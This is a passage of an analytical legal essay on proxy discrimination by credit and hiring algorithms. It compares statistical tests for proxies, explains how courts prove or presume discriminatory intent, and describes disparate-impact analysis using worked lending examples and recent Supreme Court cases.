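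Prince and Schwarcz had in mind a regression that predicts claims, and running the check on prices instead has another drawback. Suppose the lender's score uses only the ZIP code, for which it adds 6 points. An auditor who regresses the score on ZIP code and race will get a weight of 6 for the ZIP code and 0 for race, because the ZIP code alone determines the score. Adding race to the regression leaves the ZIP code's weight unchanged, although half of that weight comes from race. The auditor would need repayment records to discover this, and those usually belong to the lender.

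Tschantz points out that the result can also depend on the type of regression. Ridge regression, a common type, tends to spread weight over variables that carry the same information. If two variables predict the outcome equally well, each may get a weight of 1 when used alone and 0.5 when they are used together. Whichever variable the auditor starts with will then look like a proxy for the other, and the auditor can only tell which one matters by using knowledge from outside the data.

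The check would probably have missed the bias in the hospital software, because that bias did not come from an omitted variable. A model can be unfair to a protected class without containing a proxy for it. Swisher writes that the software treated past spending as a "proxy" for need, but there cost stands in for health rather than for a protected class.

### Causes and components

Other researchers define proxies by cause and effect. Tschantz describes a definition by Kilbertus and colleagues, under which a proxy is a variable that the trait influences, directly or indirectly. Home address and attendance at a women's college both fit, because race influences where people live and sex determines who can attend the college. But the definition misses some obvious proxies. An employer that wants to avoid workers with high medical costs could screen them out by requiring everyone to gather shopping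 carts. Willingness to gather carts and low medical costs both come from good health, and neither causes the other.

A stricter definition in the survey requires the variable and the trait to predict each other. Tschantz's counterexample is a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. A person's locker number predicts their sex, but their sex does not predict the number, so the locker number is not a proxy under this definition. The definition also excludes attendance at a women's college, since few women attend one.

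A variable can also reveal a trait without affecting anyone's score, which is why Yeom and colleagues require influence as well as association. For a linear model Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, they define a component as

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1.

A component can contain all, part or none of a term. The component's association is its squared correlation with the trait, and its influence is its variance as a share of the variance of the model's output, Var(P)/Var(Ŷ). A component is a proxy if both numbers reach chosen thresholds. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting these thresholds much above 0.05.

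They tried this on a model that predicts violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 variables, after removing those that measured race directly. The strongest association between any single variable and a community's racial make-up was 0.73, but a component of 58 variables had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. They then imitated a Chicago police model that used eight variables to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They found only weak proxies in this second model, since no component with an association of 0.04 or more had an influence as high as 0.05.

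A definition based only on association and influence would still count the doctor's genetic test as a proxy, because the test determines the prediction and correlates with race. Yeom and colleagues therefore let the auditor exempt a variable, for example because it directly causes the outcome. In the Chicago model they exempted gang membership, which left no component with an association above 0.033. The exemption does not cover combinations of the exempt variable with others that reveal the trait much better than that variable does alone. The mathematics cannot determine whether gang membership should be exempt, because that depends on whether using it is justified.

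The method also measures only straight-line relationships in linear models. If a lender uses renting, car loans and their product as inputs to a regression, the method applies, and the model's output has an association of 0.64 with the group. The method does not cover a neural network that learns the same pattern in its inner layers.

### Comparing whole models

In 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down race-based university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. The Court repeated an old warning that what "cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", but it did not explain how to recognise a forbidden proxy. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, the legal scholar Frank Fagan suggests that, among models that achieve a lawful goal equally well, the law should favour the one with the least total "proxy power", meaning the one in which the protected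 trait indirectly explains the least.

For example, an employer wants to hire 100 people and has a model that forecasts how much profit each applicant will bring in. The model recommends 60 men and 40 women if it includes undergraduate subject, and 50 of each if it doesn't. The forecast profit is $20 million either way, so the employer should drop the variable. Fagan's test would let the doctor keep the genetic test, since no other variable predicts the disease as well.

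The comparison requires a measurable goal, such as loan repayment, so it doesn't suit Harvard's aim of training future leaders. The comparison also becomes difficult when a change that helps women reduces the number of Native Americans hired. For close cases, Fagan suggests that courts ignore differences in proxy power below a threshold, perhaps 5 per cent.

The main weakness is in how to measure proxy power. One of Fagan's methods is to add race to a model and measure the rise in R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. This can give the wrong ranking, because if a model has already reconstructed race perfectly, adding race contributes nothing and the measured proxy power is zero.

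In the example of renters and car loans, a regression on the two features without their product explains none of the variation in defaults, and adding the group raises R-squared to 2.0 per cent. With the product included, R-squared starts at 1.3 per cent, so adding the group raises it by only 0.7 percentage points. Judged by that increase, the model with the product appears to have less proxy power, even though it can sort people by group and the other model cannot. Fagan warns that R-squared can mislead and offers another measure, which multiplies each variable's correlation with the trait by its importance in the model, but says it may also be inaccurate.

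### Can race be separated from its proxies?

All these tests treat race and its proxy as separate things. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, disputes this. It begins with the courts, which have never settled on a definition. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Supreme Court considered a Hawaiian law that let only descendants of people living in the islands in 1778 elect the trustees of an agency for native Hawaiians. A mostly white person with one such ancestor could vote, while a Polynesian whose family came later could not. The Court still held that ancestry was a proxy for race.

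In *Williams v. Dart*, a federal appeals court considered the case of a Chicago sheriff who had kept people in jail after judges granted them bail. The court accepted neighbourhood and arrest history as plausible proxies for race, but did not decide whether the criminal charge, which also correlates with race, was one too. Another appeals court ruled for a company that had withdrawn a job offer from a Black woman because she would not cut off her dreadlocks. It reasoned that the law protects traits people cannot change, which might include hair texture but not a hairstyle. By that reasoning, a ZIP code could not be a proxy either, since people can move.

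The article's deeper objection is that American officials used these same features to decide what race people were. Nineteenth-century judges looked at hair and noses. Census takers recorded people of mixed white and Native American descent as white if they lived among white people, and as Indian if they lived among Indians. If neighbourhood helped to define race, the article argues, it makes no sense to divide the effect of a ZIP code into a racial part and a neutral part. Measuring a model's outputs doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to decide how large a racial gap is acceptable.

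The article makes a good case that judges and programmers rely on intuition and present it as fact. Its objection to the statistical tests is less convincing. The coefficient-shift check requires a record of how people are classified today, but using that record doesn't require believing that the classification is natural. The drop from 6 points to 3 in the ZIP code example is a fact about recorded race and defaults. The check cannot establish that the remaining 3 points are neutral. House prices in that ZIP code may have fallen because white buyers avoided it, in which case the supposedly neutral part also has a racial history. The objection is also weaker for a trait such as age, which a birth certificate settles without reference to credit history.

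### Three cases compared

The table applies the tests to the ZIP code, the women's college and the "exactly one" rule, assuming in each case that the model uses nothing else. In the college example, an employer is predicting who will leave within two years. Women in the employer's records were 10 percentage points more likely to leave than men, and attending the college itself made no difference.

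| Test for a proxy | ZIP code | Women's college | Exactly one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions carry more than 0.1 bits about the trait | No (0.07) | No (0.02) | Yes (0.53) |
| At least 90 per cent of people with some value of a single variable belong to one group | No (80) | Yes (100) | No (50 for each feature) |
| Predictive power comes at least partly from the trait | Yes (weight falls from 6 to 3) | Yes (5 to 0) | Yes (8 to 0) |
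| Predictive power comes only from the trait | No | Yes | Yes |
| The trait influences the variable | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Squared correlation above 0.05, and influential | Yes (0.09) | No (0.02) | Yes (0.64) |
| An equally good model has less proxy power | Depends on the alternatives | Probably, as dropping it costs almost no accuracy | Depends on the alternatives |
| The designer chose it in order to reach the group | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer |

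Only Prince and Schwarcz's "at least in part" test flags all three without also flagging the doctor. It is therefore the most useful of these definitions, but it is hard to apply. The auditor needs data on both the trait and the outcome, and has to think of testing the combination of renting and car loans, because in a regression that only adds up the two features, both weights are zero whether or not the group is included.

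Only the last row of the table requires evidence of the designer's state of mind. It follows the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who, as quoted by Tschantz, defines proxy discrimination as choosing one group "in order to" reach another. Most of the literature treats this purpose as making the discrimination worse, not as part of the definition. Prince and Schwarcz treat it as one of two ways to meet the test. Fagan's comparison does not require it, although Fagan thinks that knowingly keeping a near-perfect substitute for race when other variables would work as well can be evidence of intent. Statistical results alone cannot provide that evidence, because modellers with different motives can produce identical models.

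## When can a designer's intent be proved or presumed?

A plaintiff who alleges disparate treatment has to prove the intent of the people behind the model, because software has none. People at the lender chose the training data, decided that the model should predict default, approved the variables and released the finished version. Proving their intent usually takes evidence from outside the model, but in a few cases a court may presume it from what the model penalises.

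### Four states of mind

A designer whose model excludes a protected class may have wanted the exclusion, knowingly accepted it, failed to check for it, or been unable to foresee it.

Designers who want fewer Black borrowers cannot openly use race, but they can pick neutral variables that have the same effect. Writers on algorithms often call this masking. The company described earlier, which used a car model, a postcode and a range of birth years to single out people with dark skin, was masking. Masking is disparate treatment even though the variables are neutral. But it is hard to prove, because a careful designer leaves no record of intent, and variables that identify a class often also help to predict the outcome.

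Tort law would also treat a designer who knew about the exclusion and went ahead as having intended it. Corbin (2015) points out in *Intentional Discrimination in Establishment Clause Jurisprudence* that tort law treats someone who acts while substantially certain of a result the same as someone who desired it. Under *Feeney*, however, merely accepting the exclusion does not violate equal protection. The designer must have wanted it, even if only as one aim among several.

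A designer who never checked for discrimination is even less likely to be held liable for intending it. Corbin discusses *Town of Greece v. Galloway* (2014), in which a town in upstate New York invited local clergy to open its monthly board meetings with a prayer. At first, a clerk phoned congregations listed in a local directory until one agreed to send someone. All the listed congregations were Christian. The directory omitted a Buddhist temple in the town, and the nearest synagogues were just outside the town limits. The town won, and Justice Alito called the omission of the synagogues "at worst careless" and wrote that he would view the case very differently if it had been intentional.

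The case concerned the Establishment Clause, which restricts government support for religion, but a designer who trains a model on whatever records are easiest to get makes much the same mistake as the clerk. Corbin calls the town's attitude indifference and argues that its Christian officials would have changed the policy if it had produced mostly Muslim prayers. She may well be right, but a plaintiff would struggle to prove how a designer would have reacted to a result that never occurred.

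Unconscious bias is harder to classify as intentional or unintentional. Corbin imagines a public employer who receives two almost identical CVs and picks the white candidate because of race, without realising it. A modeller could make a similar error by treating a missed payment to a payday lender as more serious than a missed credit-card payment, without ever examining why. Race affects both decisions, but neither person has a conscious purpose for a court to find.

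A designer could not have foreseen some exclusions, even with every reasonable check. A neural network might combine dozens of variables in a way that excludes applicants only in a city where nobody has tested it. The designer is then not liable for intentional discrimination, and the applicant has to rely on a law that covers unintended discriminatory effects.

### Keeping a model after an audit

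Intent can also form after a model is in use. *Feeney* defines discriminatory purpose as having "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action because of its effect on a group. A lender that renews its model each year therefore makes a new decision each time.

Suppose a lender releases a model in January without checking how it affects different groups. In June an auditor reports that the model rejects Black applicants at more than twice the rate of white applicants, and traces much of the gap to one combination of variables. In December the lender renews the model unchanged. The lender can no longer claim ignorance, but its knowledge shows only that it accepted the gap, which is not enough to prove intent under *Feeney*.

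The town of Greece had a similar warning. After people complained, it invited a Jewish layman, the chair of a Baha'i temple and a Wiccan priestess. Corbin reports that the town went back to choosing only Christians once it had won in the trial court. The Supreme Court still found no intent to exclude anyone.

An audit matters more as evidence of intent when it comes with an alternative model. If the alternative predicts default just as well with half the gap, and the lender rejects it, the lender needs a reason other than accuracy for accepting the gap. The cost of testing and approving a new model might be a good reason. Without one, a court could reasonably infer that the lender wanted the gap. If the alternative is noticeably less accurate, the lender can still explain that it accepted the gap for the sake of accuracy.

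Where liability depends only on purpose, lenders have an incentive to avoid audits, because an audit can produce evidence against a lender whose ignorance would otherwise have protected it.

### A tax on yarmulkes

Evidence that a designer wanted to exclude a class is usually in the designer's own files, but a plaintiff can sometimes argue that the practice itself shows intent. The best-known statement of this presumption comes from *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993), in which clinics sued over protests by the anti-abortion group Operation Rescue. They sued under a conspiracy law that dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1871, according to MTSU's *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic (1993)*. *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic 506 U.S. 263 (1993)*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that the Court had read this law to require "class-based, invidiously discriminatory animus".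 The clinics argued that the protesters were acting against women, since it is women who have abortions.

Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, accepted that opposition to an activity can reveal opposition to the people who engage in it. A legal blog post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Status, Conduct, and the Yarmulke Tax*, reproduces the passage. It sets three conditions:

- Somebody targets the activity.
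- The activity is "such an irrational object of disfavor" that dislike of the activity itself is not a believable motive.
- A particular class of people engages in it "exclusively or predominantly".

If all three conditions hold, an intent to disfavour the class "can readily be presumed". Scalia's example was "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." Hardly anyone objects to a small round cap for its own sake, so a legislature that taxes it presumably means to target the people who wear it.

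The Court refused to apply the presumption to the protesters, even though they had targeted abortion and only women have abortions. The majority held that opposition to abortion "cannot possibly be considered such an irrational surrogate" for opposition to women, because people can object to abortion for reasons unrelated to their views about women. Scalia did not require hostility, however. Wanting to "save" women from a combative profession such as law, because they are women, would also have counted as a purpose directed at women.

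Justice Stevens, dissenting, objected to the condition that the activity be an irrational object of disfavour. He argued that a tax on yarmulkes would still be a tax on Jews even if the authorities really wanted to discourage yarmulkes. He also noted that many Jews do not wear them, just as many women do not seek abortions, but that a court could still find that the tax targeted Jews.

*Bray* is weak authority for a case about a credit model because it concerned a conspiracy law, and the Court described the presumption only to say that it did not apply. Justice Kagan relied on the yarmulke sentence in a 2022 dissent about a health plan that paid little for outpatient dialysis. Almost everyone with end-stage kidney disease needs dialysis and hardly anyone else does, so she thought limiting payment for it amounted to limiting payment for those patients. But an insurer has an obvious financial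 reason to pay less for dialysis, so her argument used Scalia's example without his requirement of irrationality. Only Justice Sotomayor joined her, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes.

Two other cases that Corbin describes may be more useful to someone suing over a model. In 1993 the Court struck down ordinances in Hialeah, Florida, that prohibited killing animals in religious sacrifice but not for food or sport. Because of the exceptions, the ban burdened followers of Santeria "but almost no others". In *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), Alabama's legislature had redrawn Tuskegee's boundary, removing nearly all the city's Black voters and not one white voter. In both cases, officials combined provisions or boundary lines that did not mention the group but together affected almost no one else, much as an interaction term can. Corbin warns, though, that the Court infers intent more readily in cases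 about religious practice, like Hialeah's, than in ordinary equal-protection cases.

### Evidence from how the model was made

When the presumption does not apply, a plaintiff can use circumstantial evidence to prove intent. The standard list of such evidence comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A non-profit developer asked a village near Chicago to rezone land reserved for single-family homes so that it could build racially integrated housing for people on low and moderate incomes. The village refused, and the developer sued for discrimination.

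*Brief in Opposition* (Barley, Sagar and McKay, 2026), written for a Maryland school board in a case discussed below, gives a non-exhaustive list of the factors that courts have taken from the decision. The right-hand column shows each factor as evidence about a model.

| Factor | Possible evidence about a credit model |
|---|---|
| Historical background | The lender used to refuse loans in Black neighbourhoods |
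| Sequence of events | The modeller added ZIP code just after approvals of Black applicants rose |
| Administrative history, including statements | E-mails, minutes and comments in the code |
| Departures from normal procedure | The lender waived its usual accuracy test for ZIP code |
| Disproportionate impact | The gap in approval rates |

The plaintiff must prove that a discriminatory purpose was "a motivating factor", but not that race was the only or main reason. A racial gap in outcomes will rarely prove that purpose by itself, unless the pattern is "unexplainable on grounds other than race".

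Software teams often keep every version of a model, along with the date and author of each change, so these factors could work better for a model than for a village vote. But the records may be hard to get. The parents suing the Maryland school board asked for access to evidence of officials' private motives, and the trial judge refused. As Barley and colleagues recount, the judge held that such access is for finding more facts about a well-pleaded claim, not for finding out whether a claim exists. A rejected borrower would face the same obstacle, so a presumption of intent based on the model's visible behaviour would be valuable.

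Even explicit statements may not be enough to prove intent. In *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), the Supreme Court considered the government's decision to end Haitians' Temporary Protected Status, which lets people from countries in crisis stay in the United States. The challengers relied on remarks by the President and the former Secretary of Homeland Security. According to the dissent, as quoted by Barley and colleagues, these included a claim that Haitians and others were "poisoning the blood" of the country. The majority assumed that the *Arlington Heights* test applied, but held that the challengers were unlikely to prove that race was a motivating factor. It found none of the remarks "overtly racial" and thought the administration's general opposition to immigration explained them. The Secretary had also ended the status of all 13 countries that came up for review.

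*Mullin v. Doe*, a California Law Review essay named after the case, argues that the President's remarks should easily have been enough to show racial animus. The criticism has force, since a general policy can also have a racial motive. But the ruling was only a prediction made in a dispute about temporary relief, and the Supreme Court called the immigration context an important factor, so a court might give a bank less latitude.

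If courts follow *Mullin* outside immigration, designers will benefit from applying rules consistently. A modeller who keeps every variable that improves accuracy by a set amount can give much the same explanation as a Secretary who ended every country's status. Even an offensive e-mail about one group might not overcome that explanation.

### Separating race from a correlated motive

When a designer says the aim was accuracy, a court has to separate that aim from a wish to exclude the group. Courts face a similar problem when either racial or partisan motives could have produced an electoral map. The Supreme Court addressed that problem in *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP*, decided 6–3 in May 2024 (SCOTUSblog).

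South Carolina had to redraw two congressional districts after the 2020 census. The legislators in charge openly wanted to make one of them more Republican, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024). The trial court found that race was the predominant factor in the design, but the Supreme Court held that this finding was clearly wrong. It required the challengers to "disentangle race and politics" and started by presuming that the legislature had acted in good faith. An unofficial summary, Supreme Court Case Tracker's *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP*, adds that challengers must generally provide an alternative map.

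If courts treated models in the same way, a plaintiff would need an alternative model. Suppose a lender approves 325 of 500 Black applicants and 425 of 500 white applicants. An expert for the plaintiff trains another model on the same data. It approves 365 Black and 385 white applicants, and the default rate among approved borrowers stays at 5 per cent. The two models are equally accurate, so the lender cannot explain its larger gap in approvals by accuracy.

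This comparison is limited evidence of motive. An expert can train thousands of models after the fact and pick the one with the smallest gap, while the designer may have trained only twenty, none with a gap that small. The expert's model shows that accuracy did not require the larger gap, but not that the designer wanted it. The evidence of intent is much stronger if the fairer model was among those the designer trained.

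The analogy with maps is also imperfect in ways that favour plaintiffs. Challengers to an electoral map must prove that race was the predominant motive, whereas under *Arlington Heights* plaintiffs need only prove that it was one of the motives. The presumption in *Alexander* protects legislatures, so a private lender would have to persuade a court that it should receive the same presumption.

### Three models

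Three models illustrate how the conditions in *Bray* would apply. The first is a hiring model whose designer deducts points from anyone who attended a historically Black college, one of about a hundred institutions founded to educate Black Americans during segregation. The second and third use the combination of renting and car loans from the earlier lending example. The modeller wrote the interaction term by hand in the second, while a decision tree found it in the third.

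| Condition | Deduction for historically Black colleges | Hand-written interaction | Learned interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody targets the feature | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| The feature is an irrational object of disfavour | Very probably | Depends on why the modeller chose it | Probably not, since it predicts default |
| One class predominates | Yes | Yes (90 per cent) | Yes (90 per cent) |

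The deduction for historically Black colleges closely resembles the yarmulke tax. These colleges differ in size, subjects and selectivity, but all were founded to teach Black students. An employer worried about the quality of degrees, or about graduates who leave quickly, would have reason to assess colleges one by one, not to group these together. Many Jews don't wear yarmulkes, and most Black graduates studied elsewhere, but by Stevens's reasoning neither fact defeats the inference of intent.

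The hand-written interaction is less clear. It adds 8 percentage points to the predicted risk of applicants who rent or have a car loan, but not both. The rule looks as arbitrary as a tax on caps, since nobody dislikes car loans only among people who don't rent, but these applicants do default more often, at a rate of 19 per cent compared with 11 per cent for everyone else. A modeller who tested all 1,225 pairs of fifty variables and kept those that improved the forecasts has an ordinary explanation for including this one, but a modeller who tested only this pair, after looking at a table of applicants by race, has no such explanation.

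The size of the penalty can also be evidence of intent. If the data support a penalty of 8 points and the modeller enters 15 by hand, accuracy cannot explain the other 7, and a court would have good reason to ask whether the modeller wanted to exclude the group.

The decision tree contains the same rule and rejects the same people, but nobody chose the rule. The training program's optimiser, which adjusts the model to reduce its errors, found it by searching for whatever helped predict default.

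### Can an optimiser target anyone?

One reply is that whether a rule targets a group depends on the rule, not on what its makers were thinking. Scalia took a similar view in the Hialeah case, writing separately that it should not matter whether a legislature "consists entirely of the pure-hearted" if its law singles out a religious practice, as Corbin quotes him. If singling out is enough, the learned interaction targets group A as much as the hand-written one does, even though an optimiser has no hostile motive.

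But Scalia was arguing there that intent should be irrelevant, and the presumption in *Bray* is a way of finding intent by ruling out other explanations. Of all the things a state might tax, there is no believable reason to choose yarmulkes except that Jews wear them, so a legislator who chose them probably had Jews in mind. We already know that the tree uses its feature because the split reduced errors, so the same inference doesn't apply, and courts should not presume intent from a learned feature alone.

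A plaintiff might object that this reason is not independent of the group. In the example, having exactly one feature predicts default only because it identifies members of group A, and it no longer helps once the model includes group membership. This is a serious objection to the rule, but it does not show that the designer knew about the connection, let alone wanted it. The connection would count heavily against a designer who did know. A lender that deliberately raised group A's risk scores because its members default more often would be committing disparate treatment, even if its statistics were good.

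The argument from accuracy is weaker when the model is trained to predict human decisions. Suppose an employer trains a model to imitate its managers' past choices, and those managers marked down graduates of historically Black colleges. The model will learn the same penalty because it predicts what the managers did, but the penalty is accurate only as a description of their prejudice. The managers targeted these graduates, and a designer who knew this and chose to copy their decisions would have little defence.

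A designer's position can also change if they discover the exclusion after building the model. If a modeller inspects the tree, sees that the split isolates group A and releases the model anyway, a person has now chosen the rule. A court can then ask the same questions as it would about the hand-written version, including whether the modeller had another reason to keep it. That reason may have been accuracy, so even this modeller may have accepted the exclusion without seeking it.

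### Intent without an overall disadvantage

In all these examples, the disfavoured group ends up worse off than others. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case in which a public body allegedly set out to disadvantage a group that still does better than average. The case, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, concerns four selective public middle schools in Maryland.

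In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, the parents' lawyers, Roper, Kieser and colleagues (2026), trace the dispute to a 2016 consultant's report, which found that the schools' programmes had too few Black and Hispanic pupils and recommended new admissions criteria. Board members said they wanted the programmes to reflect the community. From 2017 the district compared pupils' test scores with those of pupils at schools with similar levels of poverty, and considered whether a pupil had equally able classmates at the local school. Neither criterion mentions race, but many Asian American pupils attended a few high-performing primary schools. At one science programme, their share of invitations fell from 45.6 per cent in the three years before the change to 31.5 per cent in the three years after.

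The parents sued in 2020, and a judge found it plausible that the district had acted with a discriminatory motive. By then the district was replacing the process with a lottery because it could not hold an in-person exam during the pandemic. To enter the lottery, pupils had to reach the 85th percentile among pupils at schools with similar poverty levels. Roper and colleagues calculate that in mathematics this was equivalent to the 93rd percentile district-wide for pupils at the lowest-poverty schools and the 60th for those at the highest-poverty schools.

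The parents changed their complaint to challenge the lottery, and the same judge dismissed it. In the lottery's first year, the Asian American share of admitted pupils fell at two of the four schools and rose at the other two. At all four, that share was higher than the Asian American share of applicants. Barley and colleagues stress that the judge also found no facts suggesting that the district had adopted the lottery to discriminate. The pandemic explained the change, and different officials had made it. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in February 2026 because the parents had not shown a disparate impact.

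In *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), the Supreme Court is considering whether the parents had to show that Asian Americans as a group did worse than their share of the applicant pool. The docket shows that the Court wrote this question itself. The parents had asked whether they needed to prove any disparate impact before a court could look at evidence of intent.

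The same question could arise over a public body's model. Suppose a city has 100 flats to allocate and 1,000 applicants, 300 of them from group A. Its model gives group A 50 flats. An official thinks this is too many and adds a neutral variable to reduce the number, which falls to 35. Group A has lost 15 flats through a deliberate attempt to hold it back, but it still receives 35 per cent of the flats while making up 30 per cent of the applicants. Under the rule that the parents attribute to the Fourth Circuit, a claim on behalf of group A would fail even if the official's e-mails proved the intent.

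Roper and colleagues describe a similar case in Boston, where a trial judge found racial animus in three of the seven school committee members and found that the committee had chosen an admissions plan because of its effect on racial demographics. The First Circuit still rejected the claim for lack of a disparate impact. Justice Alito, dissenting when the Supreme Court declined to hear an earlier case from Virginia, wrote that requiring disparate impact in this way "effectively licenses official actors to discriminate" against any group that continues to outperform others.

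The Second and Third Circuits have taken a different view. In a case about New York's selective high schools, the challengers alleged that the city had designed a special admissions route to exclude Asian Americans. The number of Asian Americans admitted rose in some years, but the Second Circuit held that a policy that excludes some individuals because of their race is unlawful even if it does not reduce the group's total. Barley and colleagues reply that all four courts require both a discriminatory purpose and a discriminatory effect. They are right, but the courts still disagree about what counts as an effect.

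An older precedent, *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), gives the school board some support. A city closed its public swimming pools after a court ordered it to desegregate them, and Corbin notes that the Supreme Court allowed this partly because Black and white residents had both lost their pools. But the people in group A who would have received the other 15 flats lost them to somebody else, whereas the pools were closed to everyone. The Second Circuit's approach seems better suited to the flats. It still requires a real harm, so nobody can sue over a bad motive alone, but an applicant's claim does not depend on how well others of the same race have done.

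A win for the parents would not settle whether the lottery is lawful, because they would still have to overcome the trial judge's finding on intent. PRRAC (2026), a civil rights research group that supports the district, notes that a lower court could still uphold the policy. The group is more worried that the justices will go beyond the question before them and cast doubt on neutral policies meant to increase diversity. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that the Court will probably hear arguments in the coming months. The parents' main brief is due on 10 December 2026 and the board's on 19 January 2027.

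## When is a harmful effect enough, without intent?

Most designers probably never meant to exclude anyone, and those who did seldom leave proof. A rejected applicant will therefore often have a better chance under a statute that covers unjustified harmful effects without requiring proof of intent, such as Title VII for jobs or the Fair Housing Act for mortgages.

Since *Griggs*, courts have developed three steps for such claims, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991 (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*). Courts follow much the same steps in housing cases. The Office of Legal Counsel now reads the steps more narrowly, as a way to uncover hidden intent. The steps below follow the traditional reading.

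Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply to a lender for mortgages, and the lender's model approves 48 per cent of the Black applicants and 64 per cent of the white ones. An expert for the rejected applicants trains a second model on the same data, but doesn't let it consider renting and car loans in combination. The second model approves 55 per cent of the Black applicants and 62 per cent of the white ones, and its borrowers default at the same rate as the first model's.

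| Step | Who must prove it | What they must prove | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity and cause | The applicants | A particular practice causes disproportionate harm to a protected class | The model approves 48 per cent and 64 per cent |
| Business necessity | The lender | The practice serves a real business need (an employer must also show that it relates to the job) | The scores predict default |
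| Less discriminatory alternative | The applicants | Another practice would serve that need with a smaller disparity, and the lender refuses to adopt it | The second model approves 55 per cent and 62 per cent, with the same default rate |

A lender that fails at the second step loses even if no better model exists, and one that succeeds can still lose at the third. Title VII also bars an employer from using business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination, so a designer who set out to exclude a group cannot use the model's accuracy as a defence.

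### How large a gap?

The lender's approval rate for Black applicants is 0.75 times its rate for white applicants, below the four-fifths guideline. The second model's ratio is 0.89, above the guideline. The guideline comes from federal rules on hiring, so a court would not have to apply it to mortgages, though statisticians often calculate the same ratio for loans. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) point out in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* that even for hiring, the federal employment agency calls it "merely a rule of thumb". They think machine-learning researchers have given it far too much weight.

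One weakness of the ratio is that it ignores the number of applicants. Courts therefore also look at how easily chance could have produced the gap. The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce if both groups had the same underlying approval rate. Here the combined approval rate is 56 per cent, so the standard error is

√[0.56 × 0.44 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

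The gap of 16 points is about seven standard errors. The Supreme Court has treated gaps of more than two or three standard errors as suspicious, so this one is well above the threshold. With only 25 applicants in each group, the same rates would mean 12 approvals in one group and 16 in the other. The ratio would still be 0.75, but the gap would be only 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

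Large lenders have the opposite problem. If a lender receives 20,000 applications from each group and approves 62 per cent of one group and 64 per cent of the other, the gap is about four standard errors, but the ratio is 0.97. A court might reasonably decide that such a small gap doesn't matter. The two tests also give different results for the expert's model, whose remaining 7-point gap is about three standard errors even though the model meets the guideline.

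The result can also depend on whether the parties compare approvals or rejections. A lender that approves 90 per cent of one group and 98 per cent of another has an approval ratio of 0.92, but it rejects the first group five times as often.

According to National Law Review, the employment agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would withdraw the relevant guidelines, effective January 2027. Title VII contains no numerical threshold, so withdrawal would not change the text that courts apply.

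### What counts as the practice?

The requirement to identify a particular practice comes largely from *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). At salmon canneries in Alaska, Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the canning lines, while white workers held most of the better-paid skilled jobs. The line workers blamed several practices, including nepotism and a lack of objective hiring criteria. The Supreme Court held that they could not rely on the overall imbalance and had to show which practice caused which disparity. It also gave them the burden of persuasion on the employer's justification.

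Congress reversed the ruling on justification in 1991, so the employer now has to prove business necessity. Congress kept the requirement that the plaintiff identify a practice, but it let courts treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if the plaintiff can show that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis".

Swisher thinks the requirement is unrealistic for algorithms. In a model with a hundred features, the disparity may not come from any single feature. The lender described earlier, which rejects applicants who rent or have a car loan but not both, is an extreme case.

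If that lender deleted either variable and retrained the model, the gap would vanish, because the remaining variable predicts nothing by itself. The gap depends on both variables, so a court that insisted on a single variable as the cause would not find one.

The exception seems to fit this case well. A memorandum in the 1991 law's legislative history gives the example of an employer that uses a minimum height and a minimum weight together to measure strength. A court may analyse the two requirements as one practice. The argument for treating two variables that a model multiplies together as one practice is at least as strong, since the model uses their product as a single number.

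Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, go further and argue that the whole algorithm is the practice. They contrast an algorithm with the decisions in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), where the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together because individual managers had decided pay and promotion in their own ways. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, and the judge in *Mobley* called Workday's system a "unified policy" for this reason.

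This argument is convincing when one model produces one score and the lender applies one cut-off, but less helpful when several programs and people make the decision in stages. Paetzold and Willborn, in *Deconstructing Disparate Impact*, call the use of two or more practices "concurrence" and show that it makes causation harder to prove.

Suppose the lender's model passes 60 per cent of Black applicants and 80 per cent of white applicants to its loan officers, who approve 80 per cent of the people they see from each group. The final approval rates are 48 per cent and 64 per cent, and the model has caused the whole gap. But the final rates would be the same if the model passed 80 per cent of each group and the officers then approved 60 per cent of the Black applicants and 80 per cent of the white ones. The applicants need records from each stage to tell which one caused the gap. Under Title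 VII, an employer does not have to justify a specific practice if it can prove that the practice did not cause the disparity.

An employer can be liable for a discriminatory stage of its selection process even if the final result is fair. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 48 Black and 259 white employees of a state agency took a written examination for promotion. According to FindLaw, 54 per cent of the Black candidates passed, a rate about 68 per cent of that for white candidates. The agency eventually promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones, but the Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the examination. The same reasoning applies to a model that screens out a disproportionate share of one group early on, even if the employer later offsets the disparity.

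### Inclusive Communities and causation

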